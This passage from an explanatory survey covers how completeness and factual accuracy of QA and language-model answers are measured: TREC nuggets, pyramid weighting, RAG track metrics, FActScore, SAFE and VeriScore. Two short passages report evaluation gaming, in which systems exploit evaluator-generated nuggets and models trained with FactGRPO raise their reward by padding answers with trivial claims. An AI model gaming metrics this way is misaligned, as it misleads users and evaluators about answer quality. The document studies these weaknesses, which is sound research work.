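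However, Wong's example of an informative response is NaLURI's statement that there was no filing with RealNetworks as plaintiff. NaLURI contradicted this elsewhere in the same test, when it listed RealNetworks among the companies that had sued Microsoft and gave a date for the end of its case. A user who believed the statement would have been worse off than one who read "I don't know". If an evaluator had scored the "no answer" category as a tie for this reason, NaLURI and START would have finished with 2 points each.

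The choice of categories can also determine which system wins. With three systems, each can earn at most two points in a new category, one for each rival it beats. START's builders said that it could answer questions about places and films, which NaLURI's network of legal cases did not cover. If an evaluator added a category for places and START beat both rivals in it, START would tie with NaLURI at 4 points. If START also beat both in a category for films, it would lead 6 to 4, although no system's answers to the original 45 questions had changed.

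One improvement Wong suggested, dividing the "no answer" category according to why the system had failed, would make this problem worse. A system that explains its failures well could then win several points for what had been a single ability.

A total also depends on which other systems take part. If a fourth system had behaved exactly like AnswerBus, NaLURI's total would have risen from 4 to 7 and START's from 2 to 4. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators must redo the classification and scoring whenever a system joins. Modern chatbot rankings also compare systems in pairs, but usually by their answers to individual questions.

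### The authors' replies

Wong expected readers to object that the questions came from NaLURI's own subject, and replied that AnswerBus accepted questions on anything and START's builders advertised a wide range, so both should have been able to handle legal questions. Goh and colleagues repeat this defence, which works better for AnswerBus than for START. The passage they quote from START's builders lists places, films, people and dictionary definitions "and much, much more", but does not mention court cases. Even for AnswerBus, the choice of subject mattered, because NaLURI could have answered almost nothing in a test on lakes or films.

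Another objection was that some questions went beyond the usual "who", "what" and "when". Wong answered that systems could already handle the usual ones, so a test limited to them would no longer separate good systems from bad ones. That is a reasonable way to choose questions, but START also failed the simplest ones, so harder wording was at most part of the problem. It seems to have lacked the facts needed to answer.

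Wong addressed the problem of who did the judging less fully. Wong had built NaLURI and prepared the questions, and names no outside evaluator. Wong conceded that classifying responses by hand is subjective, that results may vary with the evaluator, and that a sample of questions may miss some kinds of response. Wong proposed consistent evaluators and, later, formal rules for writing questions and classifying responses. Consistency would not have removed any bias in NaLURI's favour, since an evaluator can favour the same system every time.

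Wong and colleagues called the method "a short-term solution", as did Goh and colleagues. The thesis explains that devising proper numerical measures would have been a research question of its own. Yet Wong also concluded from the result that deeper language understanding and reasoning had improved answer quality. Even with a fair score, the test could not establish this, because the three systems differed in nine of the ten components Wong listed and in the facts they could access. A black-box comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

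Goh and colleagues planned to let users contribute questions and to have independent judges decide whether the answers were correct. The judges' decisions would accumulate over time, and every system would answer the same questions. This would have stopped developers from judging their own systems and made the correctness of individual answers part of the evaluation. However, the judges would still follow the process already described, and Goh and colleagues did not specify how to convert the judges' decisions into points.

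## How is completeness measured in summaries and reports?

TREC's 2003 formula for definition questions, such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?", calculates a completeness score from assessors' decisions about nuggets. A nugget is a single piece of information that a good answer should or may contain. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a trial of the formula on eight systems and 25 questions.

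An assessor reads every system's response and a definition written by the question's author, then lists the nuggets. Each nugget must be specific enough that the assessor can decide, yes or no, whether a response contains it. The assessor marks a nugget as "vital" if a definition would not be good without it, and as "okay" otherwise. The assessor then ticks the nuggets that appear in each response, regardless of wording, and counts a repeated nugget once.

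An assessor listed six nuggets for the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The vital ones were his work as an actor, his accident, and his treatment. The okay ones were his campaigning on spinal cord injuries, his autobiography, and his campaigning on embryo research. One system returned five fragments of news articles. They mentioned his acting, the riding accident, and his role as "a spokesman for the cause", so the response contained two vital nuggets and one okay nugget. Another fragment, "the name attraction", was uninformative.

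### The TREC formula

Recall is the share of the vital nuggets that a response contains. Precision should be the share of the response's information that is on the list, but calculating it would require an assessor to count every piece of information in the response. Assessors who tried this before the trial found it unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could contain two pieces of information or five. Recall alone is also inadequate, because padding a response does not lower its recall.

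TREC therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision, an idea that came from the evaluation of summaries. Every nugget in the response, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

recall = vital nuggets returned / vital nuggets on the list

allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets returned + okay nuggets returned)

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

A response within its allowance has a precision of 1. For a longer one, the last formula comes to the allowance divided by the length. The F-measure then combines recall and precision. TREC set β at 5 in 2003 and at 3 in the next two years. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, writes the later version as

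F = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

If the response about Reeve had been 500 characters long, its recall would be 2/3, or 0.67. Its three nuggets give it an allowance of 300 characters, so its precision would be 300/500, or 0.60. F would then be about 0.66, whether β is 3 or 5. The real response had about 170 characters, within its allowance, so the empty fragment did not lower its precision of 1. Its F at β = 3 would be 0.69.

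This score depends mostly on recall. An answer that contained all three vital nuggets and one okay nugget but ran to 2,000 characters would have a precision of only 0.20. Its F at β = 3 would still be 0.71, higher than that of the 500-character response. At β = 1, it would score 0.33 and the shorter response 0.63. Voorhees called the β value of 5 arbitrary, but assessors had also emphasised content far more than organisation when they gave the responses overall marks.

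Okay nuggets can slightly change a response's score, although they were meant to neither raise nor lower it. If the 500-character response lost its okay nugget and 100 characters of text with it, its precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and its F from 0.66 to 0.65. The formula measures only completeness and length, so it penalizes a false statement for its length at most, and a response can score well while misleading the reader.

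The trial also tested whether the result depended on the assessor. Two assessors judged each question. They first marked every response out of ten for content and organisation, and Kendall's tau between the two resulting rankings of the eight systems was 0.71. Each assessor then made a nugget list and scored the responses against it. Tau rose to 0.93, with the rankings differing only in the order of two systems that had almost equal scores. The scores varied more than the rankings did. The best system's average F was 0.69 with one set of lists and 0.76 with the other.

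The choice of β mattered more than the choice of assessor. When Voorhees lowered β to give precision more weight, a system whose answers averaged only 165 characters rose from fourth place to first.

### When one nugget decides the score

Scoring is close to all-or-nothing when a question has few vital nuggets. In 2005, the list for one question about the F-16 fighter had a single vital nugget, that the first F-16s were built in 1974. A system that described the aircraft well but left out that date scored zero.

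In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) found that the median score of all the competing entries was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. On those questions, the score could not separate a poor answer from a very poor one. They blamed the choice between the labels "vital" and "okay", which forces an assessor to treat a fairly important fact as either essential or worth nothing.

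Researchers evaluating summaries had already found a way to avoid that choice. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) observed that several people summarising the same articles will choose different facts, and that many of their summaries are equally good. The main contest for summarising programs nevertheless compared each summary with a single human one. Under that method, some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5.

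The *pyramid method* collects several human summaries and splits them into content units no longer than a clause. The weight of a unit is the number of summaries that express it. For example, four people summarised news about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit has a weight of 3. Units that many people included form the narrow top of the pyramid, and those that only one person included form the base.

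A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. If a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four units of weight 3, the best summary with four units has a total of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that is in none of the reference summaries, and so has weight 0, has a total of 10 and scores 10/14, or 0.71. Six combinations of units would get full marks, since any two of the four units of weight 3 will do. The method can therefore give full marks to several good answers, which isn't possible when scoring against a single reference answer.

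Because the best possible total depends on the number of units in the summary, a summary with a single unit of weight 4 also scores 1. The score measures how well the writer chose what to include, given how much was included. That was reasonable for Nenkova and Passonneau's summaries, which were all supposed to be about 100 words long, but it would be a poor measure of completeness for answers of very different lengths.

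The weights are unreliable if they come from too few people. Nenkova and Passonneau scored four human summaries of news about a crisis at Philippine Airlines, first against pyramids built from three other summaries and then against pyramids built from nine.

| Writer | Three summaries in the pyramid | Nine summaries in the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| H | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| I | 0.59 | 0.60 |
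| J | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The ranking reversed completely. Writer A had left out four facts that most of the additional writers thought worth including, such as that the airline had asked Cathay Pacific for help and that the country's president had brokered the end of a strike. This was the worst of three cases. The ranking for Lockerbie stayed the same, and in the remaining set two adjacent entries swapped places.

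Nenkova and Passonneau also compared summaries in pairs, treating the results from a pyramid built from nine summaries as correct. A pyramid built from one summary gave the wrong result in 35% of comparisons, and one built from five did so in 10%. Most of the errors with five were failures to detect a difference between summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau recommended building a pyramid from four or five summaries.

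### Weighted nuggets

Lin and Demner-Fushman applied the same idea to nuggets, with less work for the assessors. They kept TREC's lists and recruited nine more people to mark each nugget as vital or okay. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest count for any nugget in that question's list. The table shows the result for AARP, an American organisation for older people.

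| Nugget | TREC's mark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest organisation for seniors | vital | 1.0 |
| Members must be 50 or older | vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest organisation whose members pay dues | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
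| Receives millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | okay | 0.0 |

Recall becomes the total weight of the nuggets in the answer divided by the total weight of the list, here 3.9. Precision stays the same. An answer that mentioned only the volunteers and the research spending had a recall of 0 under the old rule and now has 0.3/3.9, or 0.08. For an answer that contained the first two nuggets, recall barely changes, from 2/4 to 1.9/3.9. The weights don't correct errors in the list, such as the two nearly identical nuggets about endorsements.

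When enough people marked the nuggets, the number of questions with a median score of zero fell to 17 for 2003, 23 for 2004 and 27 for 2005. Lin and Demner-Fushman thought the remaining zeros reflected the systems' poor performance.

Weighting also brought the rankings closer to those that individual assessors would have produced. Rankings based on TREC's own marks had an average tau of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the year, with rankings based on one other person's marks. For the weighted rankings, the average was 0.93 to 0.94. Part of this gain is automatic, because each person's marks had gone into the weights. Adding a second assessor clearly improved agreement and adding more helped little, but it took about five assessors to remove most of the avoidable zeros.

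TREC adopted the weights in 2006. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, found that the weights made scores more stable and better at distinguishing between systems, with little extra work.

### Nuggets for answers by language models

Assessors still had to write the nuggets and look for them in every answer, which takes too long when dozens of systems each write hundreds of words. In 2024, TREC began a contest in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by a search. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes AutoNuggetizer, a program that uses language models to write the nuggets and find them in the answers. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) present AutoNuggetizer as an automated form of the 2003 method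 and compare its results with human annotations.

The 2025 contest used longer requests. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that systems received 105 requests of two or three sentences each and could use at most 400 words per answer. In one request, the writer asks about the effect of sport on society, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side", and about how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports.

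The organisers could not find enough requests of this kind, so they had a program write them from groups of related queries, such as "Are professional athletes overpaid?" Models then divided each request into at most ten sub-topics, and people checked the result. The sports request has nine sub-topics, including pay, inclusion and advances in equipment.

Several language models drafted nuggets from the documents relevant to the request, and another model call merged the drafts and marked each nugget vital or okay. Human assessors then edited the list, and could rewrite unclear nuggets, split long ones and change the marks. They also assigned each nugget to a sub-topic, adding one when none fitted.

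An answer can support a nugget fully, partly or not at all. *Strict vital recall* is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. *Sub-topic coverage* is the share of sub-topics for which the answer fully supports at least one nugget, whether vital or okay. The table shows five of the nuggets for the sports request and how far one answer supports each.

| Nugget | Mark | Sub-topic | Support in the answer |
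|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | vital | Pay | Full |
| Events such as the Olympics and World Cup foster national pride | vital | Culture | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | vital | Business | Partial |
| Sports foster social cohesion and community identity | okay | Society | Full |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | okay | Business | None |

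On these five nuggets, strict vital recall is 1/3. If partial support earned half a point, it would be 2/3. Coverage is 2/4, because the answer fully supports one nugget on pay and another on society. A single sentence about unequal pay covers the whole pay sub-topic, so coverage reflects an answer's breadth much more than its depth. Neither measure penalizes length; answers are limited to 400 words instead.

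Assessors had time to do all of this by hand for only 20 entries and 22 requests, which they chose according to their own preferences. Strict vital recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, with a median of 0.25, and coverage ranged from 0.16 to 0.70. The same entry scored highest on both, fully stating about two in five of the vital nuggets and touching on seven in ten of the sub-topics. Another entry ranked third on strict vital recall but ninth on coverage, presumably because its answers covered fewer sub-topics in more detail.

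The best system's recall of 0.39 does not mean that its answers were 39% complete in the ordinary sense, because partial support earned no credit and nobody tested whether a good writer could fit all the vital nuggets into 400 words. The score also depends on who does the matching. When a model matched the same edited nuggets, the best entry's recall rose to 0.48.

### Nuggets as questions

RAGTIME, another TREC contest held in 2025, asked for reports based on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an archaeologist about to lead an expedition in South America who wants a report on theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu. Assessors scored reports of up to 2,000 characters.

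A nugget in RAGTIME is a question with one or more acceptable answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, use the height of the Statue of Liberty to show the advantage of questions over statements. If one document gives the height as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, those statements would be two nuggets, and a report that gave the height once would miss one of them. "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" is one nugget with two acceptable answers. An evaluator can also require all the listed answers, which suits a question about the causes of a war, for example. RAGTIME accepted any one answer for every question, so a report that named one of three theories could get the same credit as a report that named them all.

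RAGTIME was also stricter about citations, counting a nugget only if every document cited by the sentence containing it fully supported that sentence. The highest coverage in the human evaluation was 0.23, and several entries scored zero. A program that scored the same reports gave one of the leading entries 0.50, compared with 0.23 in the human evaluation.

The scores of 0.23 and 0.39 don't show that RAGTIME's systems were less complete than those in the RAG contest, because the RAG contest judged citations separately and still counted a nugget with a bad citation towards recall. RAGTIME's figures may also be too low. Because of an assignment error, assessors never made 7,961 of the 25,032 citation decisions. A language model made them instead, and the resulting coverage scores correlated almost perfectly with those obtained by counting every missing decision against the system.

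Systems also wrote reports of up to 10,000 characters, five times the limit for short reports. Only the program scored these longer reports. The best coverage it measured rose only from 0.50 for short reports to 0.64 for long ones.

### Could a reader pass an exam?

Once the nuggets are written as questions, an evaluator can use them as an exam for a reader who has seen only the system's answer. The score is the share of questions the reader gets right. After reading the fragments about Christopher Reeve, for example, a reader could say what Reeve did for a living and how the injury happened, but not what treatment followed.

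Such an exam measures what a reader can learn from the answer, which is close to what the students who used KAAS wanted. An assessor working from a list of nuggets may recognise one in a phrase that would mean nothing to a newcomer. The weakness of an exam is that the reader may already know the material. Anyone who has seen Reeve in a film can answer the question about his work, whatever the system wrote. If a reader gets four of ten questions right beforehand and seven afterwards, the system's answer accounts for only three. The problem is worse when the reader is a language model, because its training data may have covered the subject.

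The Rubric Autograder Workbench, which Li and colleagues describe briefly, does not need a reader. A language model writes questions from the request alone, and a model then rates how well the report addresses each one from 0 to 5. The questions are easy to produce, and the scale allows partial credit. However, a report can address a question at length and still get it wrong. Li and colleagues add that these questions are only sometimes as good as those people write. A model that has not read the documents may ask about things they do not cover, or miss facts it has never come across.

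### Complete according to whom?

Each of these methods measures completeness against a list of nuggets, units or questions that somebody has chosen, and a different list can give a very different score. In a practice round of RAGTIME, for example, models turned the passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146 questions per request. In the main contest, assessors wrote the questions themselves, with an average of 16 per request. A 2,000-character report has 125 characters for each of 16 questions but fewer than 14 for each of 146, so even a good report of that length could not have done well on the longer list.

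A list of nuggets can also leave out important facts. TREC's assessors drew on the competing systems' answers when they wrote nuggets, so a later system gets no credit for including a fact nobody else had found. Under the 2003 formula, it may even lose points for the extra length.

Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, measured a similar effect for factoid questions, where the list held documents known to support the right answers. When Lin removed the documents that only the group behind the best 2003 entry had contributed, that entry's score fell from 0.649 to 0.446 and its rank from first to seventh. A person's correct answers to 100 questions from the year before scored only 0.53, mostly because the supporting documents were missing from the list. Nugget scoring should suffer less, since an assessor can recognise a listed fact whatever document it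 came from, but a fact missing from the list still earns no credit.

A different list may change the scores without changing the ranking much. In Voorhees's trial, two assessors' lists produced nearly the same ranking, though the lists were not fully independent because both assessors had read the same responses and the same definition. Li and colleagues replaced the human lists with ones that a model had written from the documents. The rankings from the two sets of lists had a tau of 0.73, so they differed on the order of about one pair of systems in seven. That is enough agreement to tell strong systems from weak ones, but not to choose between systems with similar scores.

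Nenkova and Passonneau accept that no list is correct. They argue that because people have different knowledge and goals, the best available standard is what many people independently chose to include. This works well for news summaries. Elsewhere, how often people mention a fact may be a poor guide to how much it matters. If ten people explained whether to take a daily aspirin, and nine mentioned the heart but only one mentioned bleeding, the risk of bleeding would get a ninth as much weight as the heart, although for some readers it is the most important fact. Lin and Demner-Fushman's version cannot add missing facts, because the extra assessors only weigh nuggets already on the list. They acknowledged this and considered it an acceptable trade-off for the time saved.

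It would help more to say who is asking the aspirin question. RAGTIME did this, much as Diekema and colleagues had suggested, by giving each request a background that described the person asking. Assessors were to consider that person when deciding what belonged in a report. Eleven of the 50 subjects came with two different backgrounds. A report on Machu Picchu for an archaeologist about to start fieldwork, for example, would be scored for completeness against a different list of contents than a report for a tourist.

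Some systems now plan a report by generating their own nuggets and then writing sentences to match. If the evaluator's list comes from the same model or a similar prompt, such a system can score well because the two lists agree, even if both omit what the reader needs. Li and colleagues tested their method against a system built to exploit this weakness. They found that the method still worked when the nuggets came from actual documents and the models came from different families, in this case Claude and Llama.

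## How is accuracy measured in biographies and other answers with many claims?

A list of nuggets can show what an answer leaves out, but an answer that contains every nugget may still contain false statements. To find them, an evaluator has to check the claims in the answer itself. A 150-word biography can contain more than 30 claims, some true and some false, so evaluators usually check them one at a time.

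The evaluator first splits the answer into claims that each state one thing, then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "she" with a name. Next, the evaluator looks for evidence, usually in Wikipedia or web search results, and labels each claim "supported" or "not supported". The score is the fraction of claims labeled "supported", which is a kind of precision.

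### A biography with five claims

Suppose someone asks a system for a biography of Anna Berg, an invented Norwegian chemist, and it replies, "Anna Berg was a chemist. She came from the city of Bergen. She developed a blue dye and won an Olympic medal for skating." The medal winner was a different Anna Berg.

| Claim | What the evaluator finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg was a chemist | Confirmed in her encyclopedia entry | Supported |
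| Anna Berg came from Bergen | Confirmed in her encyclopedia entry | Supported |
| Bergen is a city | True, but trivial | Supported |
| Anna Berg developed a blue dye | Confirmed in her encyclopedia entry | Supported |
| Anna Berg won an Olympic medal for skating | True only of the skater | Not supported |

The score is 4/5, or 0.80. An evaluator who dropped "Bergen is a city" because it gives no information about Berg would score the answer 3/4, or 0.75. A program that checks the last claim by searching the web for "Anna Berg won an Olympic medal for skating" will find pages about the skater and may label the claim supported. That would raise the score to 5/5, even though the answer combines facts about two different people.

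### FActScore and the biographies of 2023

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most later ones build on. They call a claim an "atomic fact". For one answer *y*, the score is

f(y) = supported atomic facts in y / all atomic facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers, so questions it declines do not count. The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because they fit these assumptions reasonably well.

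The researchers picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly across combinations of four world regions and five levels of fame, and asked three systems for a biography of each. A language model drafted the list of atomic facts, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators, experienced in fact-checking, labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The work cost about $4 per biography.

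| System (2023) | Facts per biography | Requests declined | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5 |

These scores are out of date, but some of the patterns behind them are still useful. All three systems did worse on obscure people, with ChatGPT falling from 80% for the most famous to 16% for the least. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. PerplexityAI could search the web, so it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page.

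Part of PerplexityAI's shortfall came from irrelevant facts, which counted against a system just as unsupported ones did. Leaving them out would have raised its score to about 85. Some irrelevant facts were about the wrong person. When asked about John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes, and the annotators marked all four facts in the sentence irrelevant, including that he was an actor.

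The human labels were mostly reliable. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96% of the facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. About 70% of the disagreements were over facts that were open to debate. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page described him as an inventor, but the article credited Alexander Graham Bell with an earlier version of the metal detector Fischer was known for. Another 21% of the disagreements came from mistakes, and 5% involved people with similar names, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. Min and colleagues also rechecked 30 of the PerplexityAI facts labelled unsupported and found that three had been mislabelled.

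An automatic version avoids the cost of human labels. It finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page and prompts a language model to judge whether the claim is true. Because it searches only that page, it is less likely to credit one person with another's achievements.

Min and colleagues report an error of less than two percentage points for their automatic scoring method, but this holds only if the evaluator picks the best variant of the method for each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. An evaluator with a new system and no human labels cannot know which variant will be more accurate. Both recommended variants still ranked the three systems in the right order.

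### Precision with a target for length

A system can raise its FActScore by making fewer claims. In the automatic test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 produced 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore adds a form of recall. In SAFE, a language model extracts the claims, replaces vague references and drops claims that aren't relevant to the question. The model then checks the rest with Google Search.

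SAFE has no list of facts that a good answer should contain. Instead, the evaluator sets a number *K* of supported claims that earns full recall. If an answer has *n* claims and *S* of them are supported, then

P = S / n

R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Unlike nugget recall, R does not depend on which facts the answer contains.

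The choice of K can make a large difference to the score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 in SAFE's original test with K at 64, but 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that test, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64. If its answers were all about equally long, they had roughly 39 supported claims each. Systems are told to give long answers, since SAFE adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every question, according to *FactAlign* (2024).

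SAFE also extracted claims that didn't need checking or couldn't be checked. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the examples "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". SAFE also split a statement that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so a system would get four points for stating one fact.

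Song and colleagues instead proposed VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. VeriScore does not score opinions, advice or fiction. Three people compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. To save time and money, Song and colleagues had skipped SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE.

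For K, VeriScore uses the median number of claims in all the competing systems' answers, which was 26 for biographies. It would probably treat "Anna Berg came from the city of Bergen" as one claim, so the example would have four claims, three of them supported. Precision is then 3/4, recall is 3/26, and F1@26 is 0.20. A biography with 40 claims, of which 26 are supported, has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.79, almost four times as high, despite having 14 unsupported claims instead of one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long answers and that longer is not always better.

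A median also depends on which systems are compared. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which compares ways of making models more accurate, adding one more set of answers moved the median for biographies to 23. Such a shift can change every other system's recall even though its answers are the same.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker. The original VeriScore took about four hours to extract the claims from 400 answers on a single graphics processor, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version.

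### Supported is not the same as true

A claim can be true even if the chosen source doesn't support it. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Wikipedia did not mention but Google Books did. A source can also be wrong. A Wikipedia passage credited Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for directing the film *Kick*, but a Wikipedia table listed only one.

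When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176 and contradicted only 9. The other 135 were undecided, such as the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, so a precision of 55% does not mean that 45% of the claims are false.

If a system cites its sources, an evaluator can ask the narrower question of whether the cited document supports the sentence. This matters to readers who want to check a statement for themselves. A citation alone is weak evidence that a sentence is accurate. In the 2023 biographies, PerplexityAI cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

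TREC's RAG contest checks citations sentence by sentence. Upadhyay and colleagues describe three weighted labels: full support (1), partial support (0.5) and no support (0). One document in the 2025 contest discussed college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport. Three sentences checked against it show how the labels work.

| What the sentence states | Label |
|---|---|
| Sport's effects on society involve pay, inclusion, culture and business | Full support |
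| Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates, but inequality remains a concern | Partial support |
| COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship but also brought solidarity | No support |

The contest turns the labels into two measures. *Weighted precision* is the total weight divided by the number of citations judged. *Weighted recall* is the total weight divided by the number of sentences in the answer. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation:

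weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50

Recall is lower because the sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. It may still be true.

To save work, assessors judge only the first document that each sentence cites, so a sentence gets no credit if only the second contains the evidence. The measures also don't reflect how informative a sentence is. The fully supported sentence about sport does little more than repeat the four subjects named in the request.

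RAGTIME's stricter rule gives no credit for partial support and requires every cited document to support the whole sentence. Lawrie and colleagues explain that a "partial" label does not record which part of the sentence lacks support. Under this rule, the three-sentence answer would score 1/3. The rule can also penalize careful citation. A sentence that takes one fact from each of two documents and cites both fails, because neither document supports the whole sentence. RAGTIME combines the share of supported sentences with nugget coverage in an F-measure, so a report with perfect citations but little content still scores poorly.

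### How finely should an evaluator split an answer?

The same answer can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a two-sentence text. The first sentence places France in Europe, and the second gives its population in 2026 as 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. VeriScore finds two claims in this text, one per sentence. RefChecker, which splits text into short statements of a subject, a relation and an object, finds four. If only the year were wrong, VeriScore would give 1/2 and RefChecker 3/4.

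Splitting an answer into smaller claims does not always make scoring fairer. One of RefChecker's four claims is only that France has a population of 64.5 million. It omits the words about overseas departments, so a checker might compare it with a figure for the whole country and mark a correct statement wrong.

TriQua is designed to avoid both problems. It keeps the main statement and its qualifiers together while a language model checks them, but scores each part separately. The model has to identify which part is wrong, so a wrong year takes away one point out of four. TriQua also counts repeated parts once. For example, it may extract "played for Corinthians" twice from a sentence about two trophies Ronaldo won with that club, once with each trophy, but it counts only the first.

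Liu and colleagues tested the three methods on 157 of the ChatGPT-written biographies from the FActScore study. With the largest version of the main model they used, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, RefChecker's by 0.085 and VeriScore's by 0.090. These averages are close, so the choice of splitting method seems to matter less for biographies than in the France example. The human scores were based on short atomic facts, which favors methods that split text similarly.

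Another response is to split less. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting can change what a sentence means, and that many sentences are simple enough to check whole. Its program maps how a sentence connects people, places and things. If the map has unconnected parts, or if linking two items takes more than three steps, the program checks each connection separately and runs new searches for any it cannot settle. Otherwise it checks the sentence whole. This method had the best average results in the paper's tests with five groups of models.

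Checking whole sentences, however, gives no credit for the true facts in a sentence that also contains a false connection. The sentence about Anna Berg's dye and medal would score zero, and the biography would score 2/3 instead of 4/5. Min and colleagues had chosen smaller units for this reason. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Evaluators can also test the splitting separately. *EAVer* (2026) compares a program's claims with a reference list and calculates an F-measure, which falls if the program misses claims or produces too many. This measures how closely the program's splitting matches the reference list, but somebody still had to decide how finely to split the claims in that list. When comparing systems, it is more important to use the same splitting method for all of them, which is easy to do.

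### Short, padded and repetitive answers

A system that answers only "Anna Berg was a chemist" has a precision of 1. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts and the share of declined requests alongside the score, so that readers can see when a system scored well by saying little or declining to answer. F1@K includes length in the score, but this rewards systems for padding their answers with easy facts.

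Padding is a real problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found biographies with many "filler" claims, which are supported but irrelevant, and VeriScore counted even repeated claims as supported. The problem gets worse when developers train a model to score well. One training method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, FactGRPO, rewards an answer with *T* claims, *S* of them supported, by the formula

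reward = S / (T + 1)

The extra 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers, since a single true claim earns only 1/2 and nine true claims earn 9/10. But an answer with three true claims and one false one can raise its reward from 3/5 to 8/10 by adding five trivial truths. FactGRPO also gave a bonus of only 0.1 to answers that a model judge preferred to a reference answer. In the first training run, some answers that drifted away from the person in the question still earned high rewards.

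TriQua counts repeated claims only once, which deals with the simplest kind of padding. Removing irrelevant claims also helps, but Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check sometimes discarded claims worth checking.

A different solution is to collect the facts before seeing the answer. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists. The evaluators already had a list of facts about each person and measured the share of those facts that the biography was consistent with. Padding the biography doesn't change the number of facts on the list, and nobody has to split the biography into claims. However, this method misses false claims, such as an invented prize, that don't conflict with anything on the list.

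### Small errors, serious errors and recent scores

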